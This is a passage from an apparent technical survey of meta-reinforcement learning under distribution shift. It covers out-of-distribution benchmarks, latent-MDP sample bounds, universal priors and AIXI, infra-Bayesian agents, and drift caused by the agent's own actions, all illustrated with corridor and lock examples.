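To give the adversary tasks that are missing from the training set, Ajay and colleagues trained an encoder and a decoder on the training tasks, much as in VariBAD. The adversary then shifts the distribution of the context vector, and the decoder turns new vectors into reward functions or dynamics. For an ant trained on targets inside a circle, the generated targets spread further outside the circle as ε grew. This prepares the agent for values outside the training range of a quantity that already varied, but not for new kinds of change.

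They also analysed a simple search problem. Suppose a goal is in one of 100 places, the agent checks one place per episode, and it does not remember where it has looked. Ten of the places are familiar and contain nearly all the training goals. The best search policy checks each place with a probability proportional to the square root of how often the goal is there. The average search times are then:

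| Share of training goals in the 90 unfamiliar places | Episodes to find a familiar goal | Episodes to find an unfamiliar goal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 120 |
| 1% | 13 | 388 |
| 0.01% | 10.3 | 3,090 |
| 0 | 10 | never finds it |

If none of the training goals are in the unfamiliar places, the regret is infinite. Placing a small share of them there is enough to make the search finite, but the agent takes longer to find familiar goals when it searches more widely. This result is partly due to the agent's lack of memory, since an agent that remembered where it had looked would need at most 100 episodes.

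The experiments used four simulated problems. In three (an ant walking to a hidden target, a robot arm locating an object, and an arm pushing a block), only the rewards varied. In the fourth, a robot had to reach a target in an unknown wind, so the dynamics varied. Ajay and colleagues compared their population with RL², VariBAD and one other method, and let each of these continue training for 250 trials on the shifted tasks. The population did at least as well as the others on familiar tasks. As the shift grew, its performance fell more slowly than theirs, so its advantage increased.

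The agent needs up to 250 trials to choose a policy, all on tasks from the same shifted distribution. This suits a robot that moves permanently to a windier region but doesn't help an agent that meets a single unfamiliar environment once.

### How far scores drop beyond the trained range

*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning...* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaSTAR, which trains an agent on recorded data from many tasks. It takes its context vector from a transformer that predicts the next state and reward. The vector is meant to describe how the environment works without depending on which policy collected the data. Like most offline methods, MetaSTAR also penalises actions that the records don't cover.

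MetaSTAR was compared with four other methods on four tasks, with the goals moved beyond the trained range. The scores below are average returns over three training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Trained range | Unfamiliar range | MetaSTAR, familiar | MetaSTAR, unfamiliar | Best other method, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running in a target direction | 45° to 315° | the other 90° | 269 | 59 | about 0 |
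| "Cheetah" running at a target speed | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 and 2.5 to 3 | −53 | −107 | −110 |
| The same, with reward only near the target speed | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 and 2.5 to 3 | 269 | 142 | 135 |
| Point robot seeking a goal on a half-circle | 22.5° to 157.5° | the two ends | 36 | 7 | 10 |

MetaSTAR has the best score outside the trained range in three of the four tasks. This supports Qian and colleagues' claim that it "maintains strong performance in both ID and OOD settings" (inside and outside that range), but only relative to other methods. Compared with its score inside the range, its score outside is 78 percent lower with the ant, 81 percent lower with the point robot and 47 percent lower in the cheetah task with sparse rewards. In the other cheetah task, its penalty doubles. Its lead over the next method in both cheetah tasks is smaller than the spread between training runs.

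In the first cheetah task, the agent loses reward at each of 200 steps in proportion to its error in speed. Unfamiliar target speeds are 0.25 beyond the trained range on average, so an agent that aimed for the nearest trained speed with its usual accuracy would lose about 50 points more than usual and score about −103. MetaSTAR's score of −107 is close to this, so it may also have been aiming for roughly the nearest trained speed.

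The ant did much worse than it would have by running in the nearest trained direction. It would then have been off by 0 to 45 degrees and kept about 90 percent of its speed in the target direction. If the reward is roughly proportional to that speed, it would have scored about 240. MetaSTAR scored 59, so its network did not simply fall back on the nearest trained direction, and neither did the other four methods.

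An agent's return can drop on new tasks partly because those tasks are harder. Running at speed 3 is harder than running at speed 2, whether or not the agent has practised it, and raw return does not separate difficulty from lack of practice. Lin and colleagues separate them by measuring the gap between each return and the best possible return for that task. Difficulty is less likely to explain the result for the ant, because the ant's body is roughly the same on all sides and no direction should be much harder than another.

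All four tests moved the goal but kept the dynamics the same. Qian and colleagues also trained a hopping robot on body masses and ground friction between about 0.3 and 3.4 times the normal values, but they tested it only on new draws from this range. Only the wind task in these studies tests dynamics beyond the trained range.

### Task families never seen in training

The hardest of the three tests changes the kind of task. Meta-World is a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object to a goal. Its ML10 version trains the agent on ten families of tasks and ML45 on 45, and both test it on five other families. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani et al., 2026) reports a success rate above 50 percent on these held-out families, up to about 40 percentage points more than earlier methods. It shows success on the training families only as curves and does not state how much success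 drops on the held-out ones.

METTA's memory within an episode is a small neural network. At each step, the agent makes one small update to the network's weights so that the network better predicts one learned summary of the latest input from another. The weights reset at the start of every episode, but the agent keeps a short summary of each finished episode and can look it up later.

Najar and colleagues removed parts of the agent one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the summaries of earlier episodes, success on ML10's held-out families stayed around 30 percent, although performance on the trained families hardly changed. So the agent learns from its earlier attempts when it faces a family it was not trained on.

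Switching off the weight updates within an episode made almost no difference on ML10. It made a large difference in a maze with a hidden goal, where the test tasks kept the same maze and changed only the starting points and goals. Najar and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that in ML10 the agent sees the goal and mainly has to identify the task family. These results weaken their suggestion that the weight updates help the agent with new task families.

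The other memory designs tested also learned the training tasks well, but some did much worse on the held-out families. Training performance is therefore a poor predictor of performance on new families.

The held-out families resemble the training families. They use the same arm and actions, and when Najar and colleagues mapped the agent's internal representations, the test tasks lay close to related training tasks. An agent that can push one object can already make many of the movements needed to push another, so some of its success may come from reusing learned movements rather than from a general ability to learn.

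### What the theory guarantees

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives an upper limit on the difference between an agent's average return on its training tasks and its average return on tasks from another distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is

[ √(2D) + √(2 · I₁/n) + √(2 · I₂) ] / (1 − γ),

where:

- D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions;
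- n is the number of training tasks;
- I₁ is how much information the trained weights contain about the particular training tasks;
- I₂ is how much information each adapted policy contains about its own task, averaged over tasks.

The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the limit is useful only if the terms in the brackets add up to less than 1.

The corridor shows how quickly the first term grows. If 5 percent of the training corridors are icy and γ = 0.95, the Bayes-optimal robot from the earlier examples earns 15.99 on a dry floor and 5.33 on ice.

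| Icy corridors at test | First term, as a share of the largest possible return | Actual drop in average return, as the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 99% | 24% |
| 100% | infinite | 51% |

The term is infinite in the last row because training included dry floors and the test doesn't. Much of the actual drop comes from ice being worse to cross, not from any failure to adapt, since even a robot that knew about the ice would earn only 6.

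Liu also splits D into contributions from the starting states, the transitions and the rewards, so a designer can see which kind of shift weakens the guarantee. The contributions from transitions and rewards are multiplied by the number of steps. If the success rate of a dry corridor falls from 0.80 to 0.75, each crossing adds 0.007 to D, but after 72 crossings the first term exceeds the largest possible return. The limit is therefore useful for long tasks only if the shift is tiny.

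The second term measures the effect of training on a finite number of tasks. If I₁ stays the same, halving the term takes four times as many tasks. But if the network memorises its training tasks, I₁ grows with n, so extra tasks do not shrink the term.

The third term remains even with infinitely many training tasks and no shift. Liu concludes from this that meta-reinforcement learning always retains some error. That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports, because a positive term in an upper bound does not prove that the error exists. Any policy that adapts to its task must contain some information about it, so a large I₂ can be a sign of good adaptation.

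### Does wide training produce a general learning procedure?

Some researchers hope that a wide enough training distribution, like that of DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, would solve the problem. If there are too many tasks to memorise, the network has to learn how to learn, and that skill might also work in environments unlike any in training. If they are right, an agent should keep improving in an unfamiliar environment as it gains experience.

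The best evidence here that trained agents can adapt to unfamiliar environments is METTA's performance on held-out families, which rises from about 30 percent to more than 50 percent when it can use its earlier episodes. Najar and colleagues also trained METTA on trials of five episodes and tested it on trials of 25, so it was adapting over much longer periods than in training.

MetaSTAR's results suggest the opposite. Outside its training range, the agent reached its final performance within the first of five episodes and then stopped improving. An agent with a general learning procedure should have kept improving, because the ant was still earning only a fifth of its usual score. But five episodes are too few to rule out slower learning, since an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would also need many more.

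Training for a wider range of tasks can also make an agent worse at familiar ones. When Ajay and colleagues used only the policy with the largest ε, it did worse than the full population under small shifts. Liu shows that adding training tasks can also weaken the theoretical guarantee for an agent used on a narrow set of tasks, if the new tasks have little to do with that set. Training on a wide range also does not ensure that the network learns everything in it. The language models failed to learn a switch that was rare in their training games.

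The agent can also continue ordinary training after deployment. Liu notes that methods like MAML could in principle adapt to any task eventually, because they keep the structure of an ordinary learning algorithm. In the experiments by Ajay and colleagues, however, the other methods continued training for 250 trials and still fell behind the population under large shifts. An agent may need a long time to overcome starting weights that suit the wrong tasks.

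The question is even harder to answer for very large agents. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that these agents increasingly show abilities that once required special training, and that it is difficult to tell how far these abilities are genuine meta-learning without precise definitions and measures. With millions of training tasks, it may not even be clear whether a test task is a new draw from the training distribution or a new kind of task.

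A more decisive test would run for a long time in an environment that differs from training in a known way, and would include an ordinary algorithm that starts from scratch for comparison. The odd-and-even corridor is a small example. A robot that had only learned to estimate success rates would earn 0.5 per crossing however long it ran, while one with a general learning procedure would eventually take the detour on even days and earn 0.65.

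## What does it cost to enlarge the set of possible contexts?

A robot treats the odd-and-even corridor as half-passable because its prior excludes a daily pattern. The natural remedy is a wider prior, but that can greatly increase the number of tries needed to identify the context. For example, suppose a lock's code is one of N equally likely numbers, and a wrong number reveals only that it is wrong. No strategy does better than trying the codes one after another, which takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average, or 5.5 tries for 10 codes and about 5,000 for 10,000.

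Adding unlikely codes to the prior doesn't slow the agent down if the true code is a familiar one. An agent whose prior strongly favours ten codes tries those first, so it still needs 5.5 tries on average when the code is among them. When the code is one of the other 9,990, it needs about 5,000. If the lock jams after 20 tries, the agent opens it in only 1 of 999 such cases, even though all 10,000 codes are in the prior's support.

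The number of tries needed also depends on how much each try reveals. Suppose the lock has four dials with ten digits each, and each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. The agent can then turn all four dials at once and open the lock in 8.5 tries on average, although there are still 10,000 possible codes.

### Learning what the contexts are

The agent at the lock knows in advance what each code would do. Often an agent doesn't know this and has to learn the contexts from many episodes, each with a newly drawn context. Kwon and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, finding a policy within ε of the best one for a latent MDP with M contexts, S states and A actions takes on the order of (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes. For a fixed number of contexts, this grows as (SA)^M.

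Their proof builds a lock with one dial per context. Each episode has M steps, and each step has one right action. With three equally likely contexts, it works like this:

1. At the first step, the right action leads to a dead end in context 3, and every other action leads to a dead end in context 1.
2. At the second step, the right action leads to a dead end in context 2, and every other action leads to a dead end in contexts 1 and 3.
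3. At the third step, the right action pays 1 in context 1. Nothing else ever pays.

Whatever the agent does, it hits a dead end in a third of episodes at the first step and in half of the rest at the second, so it learns nothing about the right actions from dead ends. It reaches the last step in one episode out of three, and then learns only whether the sequence it tried was right. With ten actions there are 1,000 possible sequences, so the agent needs about 1,500 episodes on average, even if it knows everything about the design except the right actions. A fourth context raises this to 20,000 and a fifth to 250,000.

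Kwon and colleagues make the lower bound depend on the number of states by replacing each step with a small tree of states, which multiplies the choices the agent has to search. They make it depend on ε by randomizing the final reward, so that the right sequence gives a reward with probability ½ + ε and every other sequence does so with probability ½.

The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of contexts, M, but not with the length of the episode. If every context is deterministic, an algorithm by Kwon and colleagues needs on the order of H · (SA)^M episodes of H steps, times a factor polynomial in M. It relies on the fact that when the same action in the same state has different outcomes in different contexts, observing the outcome rules out at least one context. This can happen at most M − 1 times in an episode. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) addresses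 the general case, with random transitions, for constant M and episodes longer than 2M steps.

### What separation between contexts buys

Learning takes far fewer episodes if someone tells the agent after each episode which context it was in, as when a laboratory identifies an infection after the treatment has ended. The agent can then use each episode to improve its model of the right context. Kwon and colleagues show that regret then grows only with the square root of the number of contexts, M, so four times as many contexts double it.

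An agent that isn't given context labels can infer them for its own episodes if the contexts differ enough. Contexts are δ-separated if the next-state distributions of any two contexts differ by at least δ in total-variation distance for every state and action. Kwon and colleagues obtained the same regret under a condition of this kind, but needed episodes whose length grows as 1/δ⁴ and a good first estimate of the contexts. In a simulation with seven contexts, a random first estimate led to a poor policy. Their method for finding a better estimate used a million short episodes on a problem with three contexts, seven states and two actions, and failed when δ was below 0.2.

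Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, found almost exactly how long the episodes must be. With L contexts, an algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of episodes only if each has at least about

log(L/ε) / δ²

steps, and slightly longer episodes are enough. At this length, the agent's history identifies the context with an error probability of at most ε. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 690 steps for ten contexts and 1,150 for a thousand, up to a constant factor. A hundred times as many contexts thus need episodes less than twice as long.

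Enlarging the set of contexts adds few steps only if the new contexts are as far apart as the old ones. Between success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a designer can fit seven corridors spaced 0.1 apart, or 61 spaced 0.01 apart. Telling the 61 corridors apart takes more than 100 times as many steps. Confusing two corridors that differ by 0.01 hardly affects the robot's performance, but a guarantee based on telling every pair apart still includes the steps needed to distinguish them.

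The corridor problem does not meet the condition, because the detour gives the same reward on a dry floor and an icy one, so δ is zero. Chen and colleagues weaken the condition to require only that the contexts differ under every policy. The corridor still fails, because a robot that always takes the detour sees no difference. With further assumptions, the contexts need to differ only under an optimal policy.

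### Identifying the context at test time

An agent that knows every context exactly must still find out which one it is in. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) assumes perfect meta-training, so the agent knows all M tasks, and measures regret on whichever task it faces, without averaging over a prior. In the worst case, regret still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, which is hardly better than learning from scratch.

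The agent does much better if every pair of tasks differs clearly in at least one state and action that the agent can reach. A 2022 algorithm that Mutti and Tamar analyse picks two candidate tasks, repeatedly visits the state and action where they differ most, and drops the task that fits the observations less well. Once one candidate is left, the agent follows the best policy for that task. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, but also with M². Mutti and Tamar prove that any algorithm with this slow growth in episodes must have regret at least proportional to M, as in the example of the lock without clicks.

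Enlarging the set of tasks adds less regret when there is more structure among them. A film service could first find out which genre a new user likes and then test films within that genre. A robot exploring unknown terrain in the dark could light a torch, which helps on any terrain. The table shows how the guaranteed regret grows with the number of tasks, leaving out the other factors.

| What the agent can exploit | Regret grows with | For 100 tasks |
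|---|---|---|
| Every pair of tasks differs somewhere | M² | 10,000 |
| K groups of at most N tasks, easy to tell apart | K² + N² | 425, with 5 groups of 20 |
| Tests that each leave at most two-thirds of the candidates | number of tests in a row | 12 |
| I policies that between them reveal any task | I | 3, with three such policies |

These rates also suggest that adding a hundred contexts to a prior requires little extra testing if one early test can rule them all out together, but much more if each needs a separate test.

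### Lists that grow

A designer need not fix the number of contexts in advance. A Dirichlet-process mixture is a prior under which new contexts can always appear. Suppose the agent has lived through n episodes and assigned n_k of them to context k. The next episode then has

- context k with probability n_k / (n + α);
- a new context with probability α / (n + α).

The designer chooses α, which controls how readily new contexts appear, and the base distribution that generates each new context's properties. With α = 1, the expected number of contexts after 1,000 episodes is 7.5, which is few enough to plan with.

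Suppose the corridor floor stays the same for a whole day, and in 60 days the robot has had 50 dry floors and 10 icy ones. It sets α = 1 and uses a base distribution that is uniform over all success rates from 0 to 1. On day 61 there is a leak, and the robot gets through on 9 of its first 20 attempts. The probability of a new context rises from 1.6 percent to 33 percent, while ice is at 51 percent and dry at 16 percent. After 40 attempts and 18 successes, the probability of a new context is 92 percent, and its estimated success rate is 0.45. The next time the corridor leaks, the robot already has this context in its set.

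The robot gets this far only if it keeps trying the corridor for long enough, and the cautious rules from the earlier examples would often have sent it to the detour first. However much evidence it gathers, every new context comes from the base distribution, which here contains only constant success rates. On the odd-and-even corridor, the robot would therefore still conclude that the floor is half-passable. The growing list helps it recognise contexts that return, but the designer still has to decide what kinds of context are possible.

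### A prior over every computable environment

The widest prior that theorists have studied covers every environment that a computer program can simulate. It gives each environment a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The odd-and-even corridor has a very short program, so it gets a sizeable weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for such a universal prior. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, but it shows what a planner with unlimited computing power would gain from the wider prior.

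For prediction, the gain is large. If the environment has a 100-bit program, the total loss grows by at most about 69, by the same log(1/p) limit as for trained networks. The prior even works for some sequences that it leaves out. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on what agents can guarantee outside their prior, describes a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. If every second symbol in a sequence is 1 and the others follow any pattern, computable or not, a universal predictor eventually gives those 1s a probability close to 1. Their paper left open what happens if those symbols are 1 only most of the time.

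For actions, the guarantee is much weaker. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine that runs it. In prediction, a change of machine adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent that acts has no such protection. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior:

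1. Choose any computable policy, such as always taking the detour.
2. Define an environment that behaves just as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows this policy, but pays nothing forever after the first departure from it.
3. Give this environment weight ½, and multiply the weights of all the others by ε/2.

Every computable environment still has positive probability, so the prior contains a grain of truth. But while the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative probabilities. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99 percent sure that departing from the policy would end all reward. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it expects a return of at most 0.01 from departing. A robot with this prior always takes the detour, worth 0.3, and never learns that the corridor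 is dry.

The construction works for any computable policy that the agent expects to earn more than ε. In a task that rewards correct guesses of the next bit, it can keep AIXI following a policy that guesses a third of them correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter show that, for a suitable universal prior, doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the highest average score over all computable environments. If the agent has a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting.

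Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind these priors unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The dogmatic prior would still be allowed if we required ordinary programs to run on the machine with little extra code, because its machine adds only 7 bits when ε = 0.01. Translating programs in the other direction takes enough bits to describe the chosen policy and ε, and a policy such as "always take the detour" has a short description.

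The agent does badly because it fears an irreversible punishment. An agent that cares only about the next reward has no such fear, and AIXI with this one-step horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. Leike and Hutter also name an important exception, ergodic MDPs, in which no action makes any state permanently unreachable. In these environments the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible one, provided that the agent looks ever further into the future.

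Another remedy is to force the agent to explore, as Thompson sampling does. Leike and Hutter also discuss BayesExp, an algorithm whose average performance approaches the optimum whatever the machine. But BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. It could also approach optimal performance by entering a trap, because the best policy left there may be simple and earn almost no reward.

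### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

A computable prior cannot contain every possible environment. An agent's environment may include its own hardware or other agents as complex as itself, and the agent cannot hold a complete model of either. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, therefore lets a hypothesis describe the environment only partially. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, often called a law, that fixes some regularities and leaves everything else open.

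For the odd-and-even corridor, a law might be "the corridor is open on odd days, and anything may happen on even days". The agent plans for the worst case the law allows, so it uses the corridor on odd days and the detour on even days. Even if the corridor's state on even days depended on something that no program could compute, the law would still be true and the plan would still earn 0.65 per crossing.

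An agent that planned for the worst case over one fixed uncertainty set would never narrow it. An infra-Bayesian agent has many laws and learns from experience which of them to rely on. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines its regret over T rounds as

T · V\* − expected total reward, where V\* = max over actions of [ min over P of the expected reward ],

and P ranges over the outcome probabilities that the true law allows for that action. The agent therefore competes with someone who knows the law but not what the adversary will do within it.

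Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an efficient learner for one family of laws. Each law is a set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome, and an adversary decides whatever the equations leave open. A simple version of the learner keeps a region of the combinations of action and outcome that it has seen so far, and repeats these steps:

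1. Choose the action whose worst outcome within the region is best, or an action for which the region contains no outcome yet.
2. Repeat this action for a block of rounds and average the outcomes.
3. If the average falls outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

The learner doesn't need to discover the whole law, because any part it misses concerns outcomes that the adversary never uses. The regret of this version grows as T^(2/3). An improved version has regret that grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the family make the problem NP-hard.

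Laws can also describe problems with states. In one example from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a law gives one recommended action for each state and a lower bound on its value, with no predictions about the other actions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes supra-MDPs, which replace each transition probability distribution with a set of distributions. An agent can use these to merge many states of a large MDP into one and leave the lost detail unspecified.

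The essay on performance guarantees gives two conditions that together ensure such an agent does well. The true environment must obey at least one law on the agent's list, and the agent must be able to learn the list, which rules out lists where a single early mistake could be irreversible. If both hold, a patient enough agent earns on average at least what the true law guarantees in its worst case. If several laws are true, this holds for each of them. Any list of bandit laws is learnable, and so is any list of laws with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from one state to any other, whatever the adversary does.

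### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agents, for problems without states. In one test, the first arm of a bandit gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward per pull. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of the extreme probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over these ranges would also choose the second arm.

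The second test has a trap. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses 1,000, while in a safe world it never does. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which but none to whether the world is risky, and it plans for the worse of the two worlds. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the action with the highest expected reward under their current belief.

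| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched the Bayesian agent with the right prior in risky worlds and avoided the very high regret caused by a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, the same as from pulling the worse arm 99 times, so it almost never used the better one.

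Every agent's prior included both worlds, so the experiment tests the effect of wrong prior weights, not of omitting the true environment. Aryal and colleagues add that their agents' regret still grows linearly with time, and they leave larger problems and longer plans to future work.

### How much does the guarantee promise?

The essay on performance guarantees concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak" and illustrates this with a hot stove. To put numbers on its argument, suppose that an agent loses 1 each time it touches the stove and 3 on each day of bad weather, and that it can't influence the weather. The agent's only law is that the weather may do anything. In the worst case, the weather is always bad, and a sensible agent, which avoids the stove, loses 3 per day.

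If good and bad days alternate, an agent that touches the stove every day loses 2.5 on average. This is less than the worst case, so the agent still satisfies the guarantee. It could follow the rule "touch the stove as long as the weather alternates" and have no regret under its law. The guarantee therefore allows foolish behaviour when conditions are better than the worst case.

A law that explains some of the good weather removes much of this room. Suppose the weather is bad on exactly those days whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, which is 61 percent of days. The agent doesn't know this rule, but it knows that days divisible by 4 or 9 are good. The worst case under this law is bad weather on two-thirds of days, a loss of 2 per day. An agent that also touched the stove daily would lose 2.82 per day, which is now more than the guarantee allows. A classical agent with a list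 of exact environments would not get this protection from an incomplete rule.

The essay considers a general fix, a law that the average loss from everything except the stove is at most some fixed amount. If the average is taken over a fixed number of days, weather with ever longer bad spells breaks every such law. If it is taken over the agent's whole lifetime, testing the law would use up much of that lifetime. A reply published with the essay argues that an agent touches the stove to test whether doing so might help, and that natural learning algorithms would not touch it without a plausible hypothesis of this kind. The reply also proposes a stricter standard than low regret, then abandons it because two true laws may share no optimal policy. Kosoy and Pathak's later bounds measure regret against the same worst case, so they do not solve this problem.

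Infra-Bayesianism loosens the condition on the prior but does not remove it. A designer can always make sure some law is true by adding "anything may happen" to the list, but for the corridor that law guarantees only the detour's 0.3. Suppose the corridor leaks and lets the robot through 45 percent of the time. If the robot's list contains the laws "at least 0.2" and "at least 0.8" for the chance of getting through, only the first is true, and the guarantee is again 0.3. Adding the law "at least 0.4" would raise the guarantee to 0.4, even though the true rate is 0.45. The robot benefits from the tightest true law on its list, so the designer still has to think of a good one.

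Learning becomes slow again, as it was with the lock, when the list of tight laws grows long. An agent with one law for each of the 10,000 codes still needs about 5,000 tries. An exact environment is a law that leaves nothing open, so the lower bounds for ordinary contexts also apply to laws. Kosoy and Pathak use this argument to show that no learner for their family can improve on √T.

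## What if the agent's own actions cause the drift?

In every corridor so far, the floor froze, thawed or leaked regardless of what the robot did. In this example, the robot wears the floor out by using it. The robot gets through with probability 0.8 if it did not use the corridor on the previous step and with probability 0.2 if it did, and the detour still gives a reward of 0.3. Always using the corridor gives 0.2 per step, always taking the detour gives 0.3, and alternating between them gives (0.8 + 0.3)/2, or 0.55.

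### Mistaking wear for weather

Reactive drift misleads an agent that expects the floor to change by itself. The earlier robot, for example, assumes a 1 percent switching rate between a dry floor and an icy one. After about 14 steps on the detour, it tries the corridor, usually gets through, and raises its belief that the floor is dry. It then keeps using the corridor, whose floor it has just worn out, until its failures there outnumber its successes by two. It earns about 0.31 per step, hardly more than if it never used the corridor.

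In the weather model, the robot's actions don't affect the chance of the floor changing, so the model cannot represent the floor recovering with rest. It can still produce the right behaviour by accident. A robot that assumed the floor switched at every step would settle into alternating between the corridor and the detour and earn 0.55. But if an obstacle kept it out of the corridor on a step when it expected the floor to be good, it would take the detour on the next step too, even though the floor was fully rested.

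*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive change, which comes only from outside, from active change, which the agent's past actions cause, and hybrid change, which combines the two. In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 8 a day for walking to its task and 10 for running, but running wears out the motors and lowers all later rewards. Suppose each run lowers them by 1 percent. A robot that attributes the decline to outside causes runs every day, because each day the reward for running is a quarter higher than for walking. From the 24th day its daily reward is below 8, and after a year it has collected about 970, while a robot that only walked has collected 2,920. Esponda and Pouzo's monopolist made the same kind of mistake by ignoring the effect of one sale on the next.

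### Letting the action move the context

The repair is to let the switching probabilities depend on the state and the action as well as on the present context. If s₋ and a₋ are the previous state and action, the prediction step becomes

b̄(c′) = Σ b(c) · K(c′ | c, s₋, a₋), summed over c,

and the update on new evidence stays as before. In the worn corridor, K gives probability 1 to "worn" after an attempt and to "rested" after a detour. The robot can then read the condition of the floor off its own last action, and it alternates.

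The belief matters more when recovery is uncertain. Suppose each step of rest restores a worn floor with probability 0.5, and the robot cannot see whether the floor has recovered. After n steps of rest, the robot's belief that it has recovered is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Returning after one step of rest earns an average of 0.40 per step, compared with 0.417 after two and 0.406 after three, so the robot should rest the corridor for two steps.

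The result is a POMDP without the restrictions that made earlier models easier. If the context is fixed, the agent can become nearly certain of it and then solve an ordinary MDP. If the context changes by itself, the agent never has a reason to give up reward to improve it. Once actions change the context, a planner has to consider an action's reward, what it reveals about the context, and how it changes the context, all together. Posterior sampling treats the sampled context as permanent, so it leaves out the action's effect on the context and would keep the robot running until its motors failed.

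### Telling wear from weather

To learn how its actions affect the context, an agent has to vary them. A robot that has always alternated between actions cannot distinguish a floor that wears out from one that the weather switches at every step, because both produce the same record.

The robot can't learn whether its actions change the floor just by varying them if its choices depend on the floor's condition. Suppose only the weather changes the floor, and the robot stays in the corridor after successful crossings and leaves after failures. Most of its repeated crossings then happen on a dry floor, while its first attempts after a detour happen on one that may be wet. From this data, it would look as if use improves the floor and rest damages it.

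Tossing a coin at every step to choose between the corridor and the detour removes this bias. In the worn corridor, attempts would succeed 80 percent of the time after a detour and 20 percent of the time after another attempt. After about 24 attempts on average, the evidence would favour wear by 100 to 1 over a floor where attempts succeed half the time regardless of the robot's actions. The robot would earn 0.40 per step during the experiment, more than the robot that attributed the drift to the weather.

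An agent that has only a record must correct for the policy that produced it. If the recorded robot mostly ran, the value of walking also fell over the record, and extending that trend would predict a decline for a robot that walks from now on. Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, avoids this in three steps:

1. For each past episode, estimate what the new policy would have earned, by giving more weight to the actions that it would choose more often than the recorded policy did.
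2. Apply the same weights again to estimate how performance would have changed by the next episode if the new policy had been running.
3. Fit a trend to these estimates, after filtering out noise that would otherwise flatten it, and extend the trend into the future.

OPEN needs past data in which every action the new policy favours had a reasonable chance of being taken. It also assumes that performance changes according to a fixed rule. Chandak and colleagues tested it on the toy robot, a car whose engine weakens with hard driving, simulated diabetes patients, and air ambulances that slow down with use while demand shifts for outside reasons. A method that ignored drift became more biased as change sped up. A method built for passive change did better, and OPEN did better still, though its forecasts became noisy when change was fast. OPEN forecasts how a given policy will perform but does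 not search for a better one.

### Contexts that depend on the whole history

Some effects build up over many steps, such as a customer's trust or boredom. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) defines the dynamic contextual MDP for such cases. After each action, a context occurs with a probability that depends on all earlier states, actions and contexts. That context determines the reward and the next state. The agent sees each context afterwards, so it has to infer the rule that produces the next one.

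If the next context depends only on the last state, action and context, the agent can add the last context to its state and solve an ordinary MDP. In general, though, every history can lead to a different future. With 6 films to recommend and 6 possible user moods, there are 36 combinations per step and about 3.7 quadrillion histories after ten steps. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) gives conditions under which a single agent can still reach the best long-run reward in every environment of a countable family, but the guarantee holds only in the limit and doesn't bound how long learning takes.

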